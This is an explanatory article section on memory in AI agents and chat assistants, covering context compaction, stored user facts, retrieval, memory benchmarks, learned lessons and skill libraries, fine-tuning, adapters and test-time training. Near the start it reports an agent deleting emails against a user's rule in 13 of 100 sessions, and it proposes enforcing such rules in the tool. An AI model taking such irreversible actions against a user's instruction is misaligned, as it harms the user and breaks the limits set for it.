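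The system should also keep the raw record. Martin describes Anthropic's managed agents as storing every event in a log that compaction never alters. Like the delivery robot's archive, the log helps only if the agent searches it, and an agent that has lost an instruction has no reason to look for it. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where it was, scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

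An agent may break a rule even when the rule is in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the inbox rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. For irreversible actions, the builder should enforce the rule in the tool itself. If the deletion tool can't run until the user presses a button, the emails are safe even if the summary omits the rule.

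## Remembering facts and preferences between sessions

During one long task, a system can use the task to judge which details matter. When it saves details for later sessions, it doesn't know what the user will ask for. If a user mentions a peanut allergy while planning a birthday cake in March, the system has to store it then to be able to use it when she asks for a restaurant in October.

Most systems follow the same six steps. The system selects what to store, writes it with a date and a source, merges it with older entries, retrieves it when relevant, inserts it into the context window, and lets the user see and correct it.

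### Choosing and writing entries

The safest rule is to store only what the user asks the system to remember. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* suggests requests such as "Remember that I don't own a car." This produces few mistakes but leaves out a lot of useful information. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about ChatGPT's memory, compares using such a system to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

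Alternatively, a language model can pick out facts by itself. It then has to tell settled facts about the user from plans, jokes and facts about other people. "My sister's vegetarian and I might try it in January" could easily produce a wrong entry. *MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests for such errors, with cases that include values the user was only considering and statements that came from the assistant. Han and colleagues add that the builder has to set a confidence threshold for storing facts. A sensible starting point is to apply the two-histories test and store a fact only if it could change the right answer to a later request. The system would then store the allergy but not the colour of the cake.

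A memory entry has to make sense to a reader who never saw the conversation. "Party next Saturday" is useless after a week, so the system should write the calendar date. It should also record when the user said it and in which chat, so that a person or program can check the original wording. If the user writes on 15 June 2026 that the removal van has reached Bristol, a good entry would be "Has lived in Bristol since June 2026", with the date of the message and a link to it.

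Builders keep these entries in several forms. A plain list is the easiest for a user to check, but it grows long and may hold the same fact twice. Text files group related facts, and a model can edit them with ordinary commands. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a folder. To change a fact, Claude gives the exact words to replace. The edit should fail if those words appear more than once, which reduces the risk of changing the wrong entry.

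A vector store keeps each entry with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so software can search thousands of entries quickly. A graph stores facts as links between people, places and things, and each link can include the dates when it was true. For example, a graph can record that the user lived in Leeds until June 2026 and in Bristol afterwards, so the system can answer questions about either period. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) combines a graph with a timeline of when the user stated each fact and when a newer one replaced it.

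### Merging new facts with old ones

*MINDSET* (Dutta, Tummala and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four effects that new evidence can have on a memory store. Suppose the store contains an entry that the user lives in Leeds. "Another wet week in Leeds" reinforces the entry. "We've moved to Bristol" replaces it. "I'm in Manchester on Tuesdays for work" is true in a different context, so both facts should stay. "I'm allergic to peanuts" is unrelated and needs a new entry.

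MINDSET chooses between these using a numerical score rather than a language model. It keeps the old versions, and its rules stop a single conflicting remark from displacing an established fact too early. That protects against typos and jokes, but it could also delay a real update, because people may mention a house move only once. Other systems, such as Mem0, leave the decision to a language model. Mem0 is one of six memory systems compared in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It extracts facts from each exchange, and a model then checks each new fact against similar stored ones and adds, updates or deletes entries.

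A false merge combines facts that should be kept separate. If the user has a daughter and a colleague who are both called Maya, and the system gives them one entry, the daughter's allergy may end up attached to the colleague. This is usually worse than a missed merge, which leaves a duplicate that the system can clean up later, because a false merge can destroy the information needed to undo it. If it is unclear whether two entries should be merged, the system should keep both with their dates. It should keep the original messages in any case.

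### How similarity search works

To search by meaning, a program called an embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers. It learns to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The search compares the vector q of the request with the vector m of each memory, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors means that only their direction affects the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. The example below uses invented vectors of three numbers each, but real vectors have hundreds or more.

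| Memory | Vector | "Is this curry safe for me?" (2, −2, 1) | "Which city do I live in?" (2, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January: "I live in Leeds" | (2, 1, 2) | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 2 March: "I'm allergic to peanuts" | (1, −2, 2) | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 15 June: "The removal van reached Bristol on Saturday" | (0, 3, 4) | −0.13 | 0.67 |

For the curry and the allergy, the calculation is (2×1 + 2×2 + 1×2) / (3×3) = 8/9, or 0.89. The search finds the right memory even though the question doesn't mention peanuts. For the question about the city, the search wrongly puts Leeds first, because "I live in Leeds" is worded almost like the question, while the message about the van doesn't mention living anywhere. The formula doesn't account for the date or for whether the fact is still true.

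One common remedy is to favour recent memories. Suppose that on 1 July the system halves a memory's score for every 180 days of its age. Leeds drops to 0.45 and Bristol to 0.63, so Bristol ranks higher. This works reasonably well for facts that tend to change, but it is dangerous for lasting ones. The same rule would cut the allergy's score to about 0.01 after three years, although allergies often last for life.

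It is better to fix the problem before the search. If the system had turned the June message into "Lives in Bristol since June 2026" and marked the Leeds entry as ended, the search could leave Leeds out or return both entries with their dates.

A ranked search also returns a top result when nothing is relevant. If the user asks for her blood group, which she has never mentioned, the search may return the allergy first. Setting a minimum score filters out some of these results, but the model still needs instructions to reply that it doesn't know when no relevant memory is found.

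### Inserting memories and letting the user correct them

A system can put a short profile of the user into every session, or search its stored facts only when a request seems to need them. Facts that affect many requests belong in the profile, because a search may miss them when they are relevant. "Book somewhere for Friday", for example, has little in common with "I'm allergic to peanuts". The system can search for details that are needed less often, such as the model number of a boiler.

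A profile is in the model's context whatever the user asks, so the model may bring her job, family or hobbies into answers where they don't belong. It may also flatter her more. Processing a 300-token profile takes little compute, so the main reason to keep it short is to avoid making the answers worse.

Users can find mistakes that no automatic check would catch, as long as they can see what the system has stored. ChatGPT may list sources below a personalised answer, which helps the user trace a mistake to a chat, a saved memory or an email. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the list may not show everything that shaped the answer. Correcting a fact can take several steps if copies exist, because deleting a saved memory leaves the original chat in place, and deleting the chat may leave the memory. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to a fact without deleting it,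 so it is no substitute for deletion where privacy is at stake.

### ChatGPT, from saved notes to "dreaming"

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users in February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. In practice, it mostly needed a strong cue, such as an instruction beginning with "remember". It saved memories only during the conversation, and they became outdated. In August, a note about a July trip to Singapore would still describe the trip as upcoming.

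In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that reads past chats and updates what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI calls this form of consolidation "dreaming". The first version supplemented the saved notes, and OpenAI says it was never good enough to work alone. Dreaming V3, released in June 2026, is a new design that replaces those notes. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. After the Singapore trip, the system should change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve free users by about 80%, which made it practical to offer them the feature.

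OpenAI compared the three generations on three tests. The factual recall test uses requests that depend on what the user has said before, such as a request for equipment that fits "my photography setup". The following preferences test checks, for example, whether a vegetarian gets vegetarian meal suggestions. The staying current test uses requests whose right answer changes over time. In OpenAI's example, a user who is back home in California asks for a takeaway that is still open, and the stale system recommends places in Singapore.

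| Test | 2024, saved notes | 2025, notes and first dreaming | 2026, Dreaming V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The 2025 and 2026 scores appear in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, and The Decoder reports the first two scores for 2024. The 9.4% is less certain because it comes from a blog post, AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*. A very low score is plausible, though, because no process revised the saved notes as time passed.

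The 2026 system still fails about one in four tests on staying current and nearly three in ten on preferences. That may be acceptable for hotel recommendations, but not for an allergy. Users should repeat an allergy in the request or add it to ChatGPT's custom instructions, which they write themselves. OpenAI compared the new memory only with its own older versions, so the results don't show whether a good search of the old chats would have done as well.

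### Claude and Gemini

Claude's memory has moved in nearly the opposite direction. An earlier version summarised the user's chats every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that, since August 2026, Claude has written short files on separate topics while the user chats. If the user says that a deadline has moved, Claude can take this into account in the next conversation. The drawback is that Claude has seen only part of the conversation when it writes the note. A background process can wait and compare several chats, but its summary may be out of date until the next run.

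On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats. The search appears as a step in the conversation, and the answer links to the chats it used. Each project has its own memory, which other projects can't read. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude leaves health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of its memory by default. A user with a peanut allergy therefore has to turn on sensitive topics if she wants Claude to remember the allergy. Claude never saves some information, such as government ID numbers, even if the user asks.

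In January 2026, Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's other Google data as well as past chats. Google's *Personal Intelligence* lists Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube among the sources. Android Authority (2026) reported that Gemini selects only the most relevant material instead of loading everything into the model. Using these sources can save the user from explaining things, since a booking confirmation already contains the dates of a trip. It also makes choosing the right facts harder, because a confirmation in a user's inbox might be for a trip she booked for her parents.

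In November 2026, Google began releasing a Memory summary that shows users what Gemini has concluded about them, which had long been hard to see. The summary sorts details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports that users can edit and delete entries and view a history of changes. The feature is officially for adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country.

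The three products have become more alike. ChatGPT can now use connected apps such as Gmail too, and all three let users edit at least some of what the product remembers. For a buyer, the main differences are when the product saves a memory, which sources it reads, and how far a user can trace an answer back to a memory. No public test compares the three on the same conversations, so their makers' descriptions are a poor basis for ranking them.

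### What the benchmarks ask

Researchers test long-term memory by giving a system a long series of conversations and then asking questions about them. The LoCoMo benchmark, in the version most papers use, has ten conversations and 1,540 questions. *CueMem* (2026) reports that plain similarity search answered 74.3% of the questions correctly. It scored 79.7% on questions that need one fact, 68.8% on those that combine several, and 68.5% on those about time.

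LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history. Some involve facts that changed, and some involve facts the user never gave, so the system should decline to answer. BEAM-100K has 20 conversations with 20 questions each and adds tasks such as resolving contradictions and putting events in order.

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested six memory systems on LongMemEval and BEAM-100K and compared them with two methods that build no memory. One searched the original messages by similarity, and the other gave the model up to 100,000 tokens of the history. Qwen3-30B, an open model, wrote all the answers. The last column shows how long each system took to process one LongMemEval history.

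| Method | LongMemEval | BEAM-100K | Time to build the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of original messages | 78.0% | 56.0% | None |
| LightMem | 64.0% | 51.5% | 6 minutes |
| HyperMem | 61.8% | 40.1% | 88 minutes |
| Mem0 | 57.0% | 42.7% | 42 minutes |
| MemoryBank | 56.2% | 53.9% | 8 minutes |
| A-Mem | 47.4% | 33.5% | 215 minutes |
| SimpleMem | 46.4% | 29.0% | 24 minutes |
| Whole history | 22.2% | 24.4% | None |

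The simple search beat every memory system on both benchmarks. It scored 88.9% on changed facts in LongMemEval, against 79.2% for the best memory system when both used the same search model and amount of text. This is surprising, since updating facts is one of the main reasons to build a memory system. A model that sees both the old and the new message can probably often work out which one is current.

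Search quality matters a great deal. When Zhou and colleagues used a weaker embedding model, the simple search's score on LongMemEval fell from 78.0% to 63.2%, just below LightMem's. A developer who tested LightMem only against that weaker search would have concluded that building a memory helped.

LightMem uses about 700 tokens to answer each question, compared with 1,800 for the simple search. But building each memory takes about 114,000 tokens, so LightMem would have to answer more than 100 questions about the same history before it used fewer tokens overall. Its answers would also be less accurate than those from the simple search.

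### Why to include the whole history

Reading the whole history came last in that comparison, but in MemOps it scored higher than two memory systems. The MemOps histories average about 61,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1-mini answered 79.8% of the questions correctly when it read all of the text. MemOS scored 78.5% and Mem0 54.3%. MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, created the benchmark. The whole-history result helps buyers judge the MemOS score, because it shows that a model with no memory software does about as well, though it has to read far more text for each question.

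The baseline also shows what kind of difficulty a benchmark measures. If a model answers nearly everything correctly from the full text, the questions are easy, and any errors a memory system makes come from what it dropped or failed to find. If the model does badly, as Qwen3-30B did, the model may be weak or the text may be too long for it, and a memory system can look good just by shortening the input. Qwen3-30B may also have done badly partly because the 100,000-token limit cut off the start of longer histories. A fair baseline should give the model everything in order, with dates and speakers' names, as *KITE* (2026) does.

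### Finding out which step failed

A wrong answer can come from a fact the system never stored, or from one it stored but didn't find. Zhou and colleagues separated the two on BEAM-100K by skipping the search and giving the model the memories that came from the relevant messages. Four of the six systems still did much worse than a model given the original messages, so they had lost information when they built the memory. MemoryBank and A-Mem had kept nearly all of it, but their best scores were 21 to 22 percentage points lower with an ordinary search. The first four systems need better ways to write and merge memories, and the other two need better search. A builder can run the same check by hand on a few dozen failed questions.

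How much text each stored item contains can matter as much as the search method, and the best amount depends on what users will ask. In MemOps, a system using keyword search answered 51.9% of questions about updated facts when the search returned single messages and 82.1% when it returned whole sessions. Hao and colleagues explain that a correction often makes sense only with the messages around it. They also found that Mem0's short extracted facts often lost detail and order even when the search reached the right session. Zhou and colleagues, however, got their best LongMemEval score with single messages, probably because many of the benchmark's questions depend on a fact that one message states in full.

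MemOps also measures how often a system uses an outdated value after the user has corrected it. The rate was 13.6% for the single-message search, 10.2% for Mem0, 5.2% for MemOS and 4.2% for the whole-session search. Requests to forget were harder. GPT-4.1-mini, reading the whole history, wrongly reused forgotten values in 25.0% of the relevant cases, and MemOS did so in 22.0%. A model may repeat a value it can still read, so a request to forget should remove the value from the store and from any text the system can search. Small differences in these error rates mean little, because a language model judged the errors and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that this judge was somewhat unstable.

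Declining to answer unanswerable questions is one ability on which memory systems did better than simple search. The best of them scored 76.7% against 70.0% on LongMemEval, a difference of two questions out of 30, and 76.2% against 61.2% on BEAM-100K. A system can also score well by finding little, since one that always said "I don't know" would be right every time. SimpleMem had the best LongMemEval score for declining, but in its original configuration it had the lowest overall accuracy of the six. A tester should therefore report this score next to the share of answerable questions that the system answered correctly.

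These benchmarks consist mostly of direct questions about the past, so they do little to measure whether a system brings up irrelevant memories. A builder has to test for that separately, with requests that memory shouldn't affect. For the user in Bristol, the builder could ask for a restaurant, which depends on both her allergy and her move, and then for the capital of Peru, which depends on neither. Other questions could cover where she lived in March and what her blood group is. Adding a second Maya to the history would test whether the system wrongly merges two people, and rerunning every question with the whole history in the context window would show whether the memory system helps.

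## Learning from experience in notes, weights or hidden states

To get better at its work, an agent has to turn past attempts into something it can use on new tasks. Remembering a user's allergy makes its answers safer but doesn't improve its skill. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages of learning from past attempts. In the first, the agent stores a run, the record of everything it saw and did on one task. In the second, it reviews that run and saves a correction. In the third, it compares many similar runs and extracts a rule far shorter than the runs themselves. What the agent learns may be kept as readable text, as a change to the model's weights, or as part of a hidden state that usually disappears when the session ends.

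### From three failed runs to one rule

Suppose an agent enters supplier invoices into an accounting system and reads dates the British way, with the day first. In one week it enters 04/03/2026 as 4 March, 05/06/2026 as 5 June and 06/02/2026 as 6 February. The accounts team corrects these to 3 April, 6 May and 2 June. All three invoices came from Halden Tools, an American supplier.

The system records each invoice with the agent's entry and the correction, and the corrections show that the runs failed. A language model then compares the three runs, finds that reading the month first would have fixed them all, and stores the rule "Dates on invoices put the month first."

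The rule explains every failure, but it is far too broad. The builder can find this out only by testing the rule on invoices the agent hasn't seen. Suppose there are 30, all with dates that make sense either way. Four come from Halden, two from other American suppliers and 24 from British ones.

| Rule | American invoices right | British invoices right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, so day first | 0 of 6 | 24 of 24 | 24 |
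| Month first on every invoice | 6 of 6 | 0 of 24 | 6 |
| Month first on invoices from Halden | 4 of 6 | 24 of 24 | 28 |
| Month first on invoices from American suppliers | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 | 30 |

The broad rule would have scored perfectly on a test of American invoices alone. Comparing the failures with the week's successful runs would also have revealed the problem, because those runs included British invoices that the agent had correctly entered with the day first. The broad rule is a bad abstraction in the sense used earlier, since it merges situations that need different actions. The Halden rule is too narrow and would not cover the next American supplier.

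### Judging runs and writing lessons

Most agents don't have staff to correct their mistakes, so *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge whether each run succeeded. The model extracts strategies that worked from successful runs and mistakes to avoid from failed ones. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of advice. When a new task arrives, the system finds similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

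They tested this on WebArena, a set of about 680 tasks on websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Flash made five attempts at each task and the system compared them before writing lessons, its rate reached 51.8%, but this took many more runs. These are 2025 models, so the gains may not carry over to current ones.

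Lessons from failures helped, but less than lessons from successes. On the shopping tasks, Flash solved 39.0% with no memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes and 49.7% with both kinds. The evidence that lessons carry over to harder tasks is weak, because they helped each model solve only one or two more of the 29 WebArena tasks that involve several websites.

The judge was right about only 72.7% of the shopping runs. In simulations, raising its accuracy to 90% made little difference, perhaps because sensible advice can come from a run that the judge misread. But an agent does need some sign of how it did. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE, a system that keeps its lessons in an itemised list of advice called a playbook. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email, ACE raised the average of four completion scores from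 42.4% to 59.4% when it had correct answers to learn from, and to 57.2% when it relied on signals such as whether the code ran. Labelling terms in financial documents offers no such signal. When ACE learned this task as it went along without correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

ACE needed 357 practice runs on AppWorld, compared with 1,434 for a rival method that rewrites the whole prompt. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also lets an agent revise the procedure for writing the playbook. It reports higher accuracy than ACE with about a fifth as many runs, though it measured this accuracy on the training tasks.

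### Skill libraries

A skill is a stored procedure for a type of task, written as instructions, code or both. Du describes an early example, the 2023 Minecraft agent Voyager. When a routine worked, Voyager saved it as a runnable program with a plain description. It could then find and combine these programs for new tasks, and it reached some of the game's milestones up to 15.3 times faster than earlier agents.

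*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks. Skills that people had selected raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. When three of these agents wrote their own skills before attempting a task, they did 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points worse than with no skills. Some never found the skills they had written, and others followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded. These agents had no past runs to learn from, so the result shows only that a model gains little by writing down what it already believes.

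Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, tested skills that came from past runs, using 150 combinations of skill writer, agent and type of task. The skills helped in 75% of the combinations and did harm in 25%. On simulated household tasks, they did harm in 47%. A model that was good at a task wasn't necessarily good at writing skills for it. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 had the highest score without skills, but the skills it wrote helped the least.

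The mix of successful and failed runs also affected the quality of the skills. Skills written only from failures were consistently the worst, since a list of mistakes doesn't tell the agent what to do instead. Spreadsheet skills benefited from mostly successful runs, while household skills were best when the writer saw many failures, which showed it invalid actions and dead ends.

A system can still learn from failures alone if it screens the lessons. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a system that drew lessons from failures on 16 tasks and kept only those that passed a check on 12 more. The remaining lessons raised success on 86 unseen tasks by 9 to 17 percentage points. There was no clear gain on a set of airline customer-service tasks, where few failures of the relevant kind remained. A builder should therefore count how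 often a mistake occurs before trying to prevent it.

*SkillLearnBench* (2026) finds that learned skills help most when a task has a clear, repeatable procedure, and can hurt on open-ended tasks. Picking the right skill can also be harder when the library is large. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) cites an experiment in which choosing from a single flat list became less reliable at 64 to 128 skills.

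### When a rule stops being true

Some rules are right when the agent learns them and become wrong later, unlike the invoice rule, which was too broad from the start. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes agents playing puzzle games whose rules they have to discover. In one game, the action that brings two markers together at level 4 has the opposite effect at level 5, and the effect reverses again at level 6. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent used the level 4 direction at level 5. In two of them, it then rewrote its program so that the direction had to be supplied each time. In the third, it only corrected the stored value, used that value at level 6, and was wrong again.

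Detailed procedures are especially risky because an agent can carry them out without much thought. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated science laboratory that had to find a living thing. Its memory returned the procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal. The agent followed it word for word and scored −100, although an agent with no memory solved the task. Vague advice would have been safer but less useful. STRATA keeps the detailed procedures and links those with opposite goals, so that retrieving one also brings up a warning about the other. With automatically created links, the average laboratory score rose from 78.7 to 96.7.

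Another protection is to start each rule with a narrow scope. *RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate playbooks for narrow groups of tasks, for families of tasks and for everything the agent does, and moves a lesson to a broader playbook only when evidence from several groups supports it. The month-first rule would at first apply only to Halden, then widen when a second American supplier confirmed it. The 24 British invoices would stop it from widening further.

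The same caution applies to sharing lessons between users. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) gave agents lessons learned on another user's tasks. The lessons helped moderately when the agents couldn't change them. Agents that could change them did about as well as agents that had built their memory from scratch.

### How rewriting damages good lessons

Many systems revise their lessons after every task, and the revisions can make performance worse even when every example is correct. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without memory. The model saw the correct solution to each puzzle and updated its notes. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

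The paper traces the damage to three causes. The model groups puzzles that only look alike, drops the conditions under which a lesson applies, or fits a lesson too closely to a few examples. Each revision then starts from the mistakes of the last one. A longer experiment compared ways of updating the notes:

| What GPT-5.4 could do with its memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
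| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Keep the original solutions, with no lessons | 76.6% |

More capable agents still declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. When it had full control over its own memory, its score peaked at 80%, then fell to 68%.

Rewriting can also destroy a memory in a single step. Zhang and colleagues saw a model compress 18,282 tokens of advice on AppWorld to 122. Accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored with no advice. ACE guards against this by changing one item at a time. Each item has an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled the agent, and an ordinary program merges the changes. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Useful Memories* found that seven systems, including ACE, each declined from their best score in at least one setting.

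Records of runs grow without limit, so keeping every run isn't a permanent solution. A reasonable compromise is to keep the original runs as evidence, occasionally write lessons from them, and return to them when a lesson needs correcting.

### Scheduled review in Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic sells a version of occasional review to developers who run agents on its platform. It calls this dreaming, a word OpenAI also uses for ChatGPT's background memory. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says the review looks across sessions for recurring mistakes, methods several agents have settled on, and preferences a team shares. A single agent would miss many of these patterns because it sees only its own work.

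According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a developer gives Claude an existing memory store and 1 to 100 session transcripts. Claude merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries, adds new lessons and writes the result to a separate store. This takes a few minutes to a few hours. The developer can steer the review with an instruction such as "Focus on coding-style preferences", but has to edit individual entries by hand. The original store is unchanged, so the developer can compare the two and discard the new one if necessary.

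The feature is billed at the chosen model's normal token price, so longer transcripts cost more. A hundred sessions of 50,000 tokens each would require reading at least five million tokens. In November 2026, the feature was still a research preview. The legal AI company Harvey reports that its completion rate rose about sixfold, but Anthropic doesn't give the starting rate.

Keeping the original store unchanged makes a bad review easy to undo, but the store can still degrade gradually if each month's output becomes the next month's input. Before switching to a new store, a developer should therefore run the agent with both versions on tasks that neither review has seen. The tests should also cover safety, since a lesson that raises the success rate can make an agent less safe.

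### Learning by changing the weights

Written lessons take up room in the context window, and the agent can ignore them or fail to find them. Fine-tuning avoids these problems by further training the model's weights on examples, such as its own successful runs, until it takes the right actions without a reminder.

Training works by making a prediction, measuring the error, and changing each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Suppose a tiny model predicts how many days a flooded room will take to dry. Two numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), describe the room, and the model has two weights, w = (w₁, w₂). Its prediction is

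w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If the room really took y days, a common measure of the error is the loss L = ½(y − w · x)². One step of gradient descent, the standard training method, is

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w = w + η(y − w · x)x

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose a kitchen described by (1, 0) dried in 5 days and the weights are (4, 0), so the model's prediction of 4 days is one day short. With η = 0.5, one step changes the weights to (4.5, 0) and a second changes them to (4.75, 0). With η = 1, a single step brings the prediction to exactly 5. Large steps can make learning unstable: with η = 3, the prediction jumps to 7 and the error doubles.

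A language model learns the same way, but it has billions of weights, and its error depends on how much probability it gave to the correct next token.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. Suppose the tiny model has learned the kitchen, so its weights are (5, 0), and then trains on a cellar that is described by (0.6, 0.8) and took 9 days. It predicts 0.6 × 5 = 3 days, an error of 6. One step with η = 1 changes the weights to (8.6, 4.8), which gives exactly 9 days for the cellar but changes the prediction for the kitchen from 5 days to 8.6.

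The model could have fit both facts, since weights of (5, 7.5) give 5 days for the kitchen and 9 for the cellar. It forgot the kitchen because both rooms' predictions use the first weight and the new training contained only the cellar. If the cellar's description had been (0, 1), the training step would not have changed the kitchen's prediction.

The usual remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old examples into the new training. One more step on the kitchen followed by one on the cellar cuts the kitchen's error from 3.6 days to 1.3, and further rounds bring it close to zero. The builder has to keep the old examples and train on them again. Rehearsal also can't add capacity, so a model with two weights can't fit three unrelated rooms exactly, however many rounds it trains. Another remedy is to penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, which protects old knowledge but leaves the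 model less freedom to learn.

*Useful Memories* distinguishes this forgetting, which comes from moving on to new tasks, from the damage to written lessons. The puzzle notes got worse even though the puzzles stayed the same, because rewriting had distorted the lessons. The remedy was to keep the original solutions and rewrite the lessons less often.

### Serving different weights to each user

Fine-tuning makes most sense when many users need the same skill, because giving each user a separately trained model is expensive. A model with 8 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 16 GB, so 10,000 personal copies would need 160,000 GB. The copies would also be expensive to run. A server normally loads one set of weights and uses it for many people's requests at once. If each person had a different full model, the provider would have to keep swapping models or use far more chips.

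Small add-on weights, often called adapters, make personal training cheaper. In a widely used method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), training leaves a weight matrix W alone and learns two narrow matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. At that ratio, an adapter for the 8-billion-weight model takes about 62 MB, and 10,000 adapters take about 620 GB. The server can share the main model between users and add each person's correction. A 3,000-token file of notes takes about 12 kB, so notes for 10,000 users would fit in 120 MB.

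An adapter fits only the model it was trained with, so replacing that model means training the adapter again. Notes are easier to move to a new model, but a builder still has to retest them. When Huang and colleagues gave the same spreadsheet skill to six models, the gains ranged from 1.8 to 9.5 percentage points. Another skill lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2 points while helping other models.

### Layers that learn while they read

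A recurrent model revises its fixed-size hidden state with every token. In the simplest case, the new state h mixes the old state with the new input x:

hₜ = a hₜ₋₁ + b xₜ

If a = 0.9, only 0.5% of an input's contribution remains after 50 tokens. If a = 0.999, about 95% remains, but irrelevant inputs persist just as long. Modern designs therefore learn to adjust the mix for each token. The state changes with each token, while the model's weights stay fixed.

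Test-time training replaces this state with a small set of weights inside the model. For each token the model reads, the layer containing these weights makes a small prediction and updates them with a gradient step on the error. The calculation is the same as in the rooms example, with the token supplying both x and the value y that the layer should learn to associate with it. When a later token has a similar x, the layer outputs something close to y. As in the cellar example, similar inputs can overwrite one another.

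Titans, a design by Google researchers, adds two terms:

Sₜ = β Sₜ₋₁ − η ∂L/∂W

Wₜ = (1 − α) Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The first equation carries over part of the previous change, so a surprising passage affects how strongly the layer learns from the tokens after it. The second removes a fraction α of the old memory at each step. If α = 0.01, about 37% of an old entry remains after 100 tokens, unless later tokens reinforce it. The model can vary all three rates from token to token.

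The layer learns more when its prediction error is larger. This is a useful guide, but surprise isn't the same as importance. A typo may be very surprising, while the instruction "Don't delete anything until I say so" may be easy to predict and still essential.

Nested learning, a later proposal from Google, treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. Some weights might change every few tokens and others only after thousands. The fast parts can adapt to the current document while the slow ones retain older knowledge, which should reduce forgetting. Developers would still have to decide what may pass from the fast parts to the slow ones. If the weight changes persist after the session, each user again needs a separate set of weights, though a much smaller one than a full model.

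### Comparing the options

| Option | Capacity | When it takes effect | Main cost | How to undo it | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written lessons | Large store, but only some fit in the context window | Next run | Extra input tokens and searches | Delete an entry or restore an old version | Yes |
| Fine-tuning all weights | Very large, but new training can overwrite old skills | After training and testing | Training, and a full copy for each version | Return to the old copy | No |
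| Add-on weights | Smaller, set by the size of the adapter | After a cheaper round of training | Training and storing each adapter | Remove the whole adapter | No |
| Layers that learn while reading | Fixed | At once | A training step as the model reads | Reset the layer | No |
| Recurrent hidden state | Fixed | At once | A small, constant amount of work per token | Reset the state | No |

When a model stores lessons in its weights, undoing one lesson is much harder than undoing all of them. Restoring an old copy also removes everything useful the model has learned since. If the lessons are written down, an accountant can find the rule about month-first dates and delete it in a minute.

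Written lessons can also be cheaper to use than their length suggests. In a test of ACE with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input tokens came from a cache, which cut the input bill by 82.6%. Starting with text therefore makes sense for most agents. Fine-tuning becomes attractive when there are thousands of examples of a skill that rarely changes and is hard to put into words.

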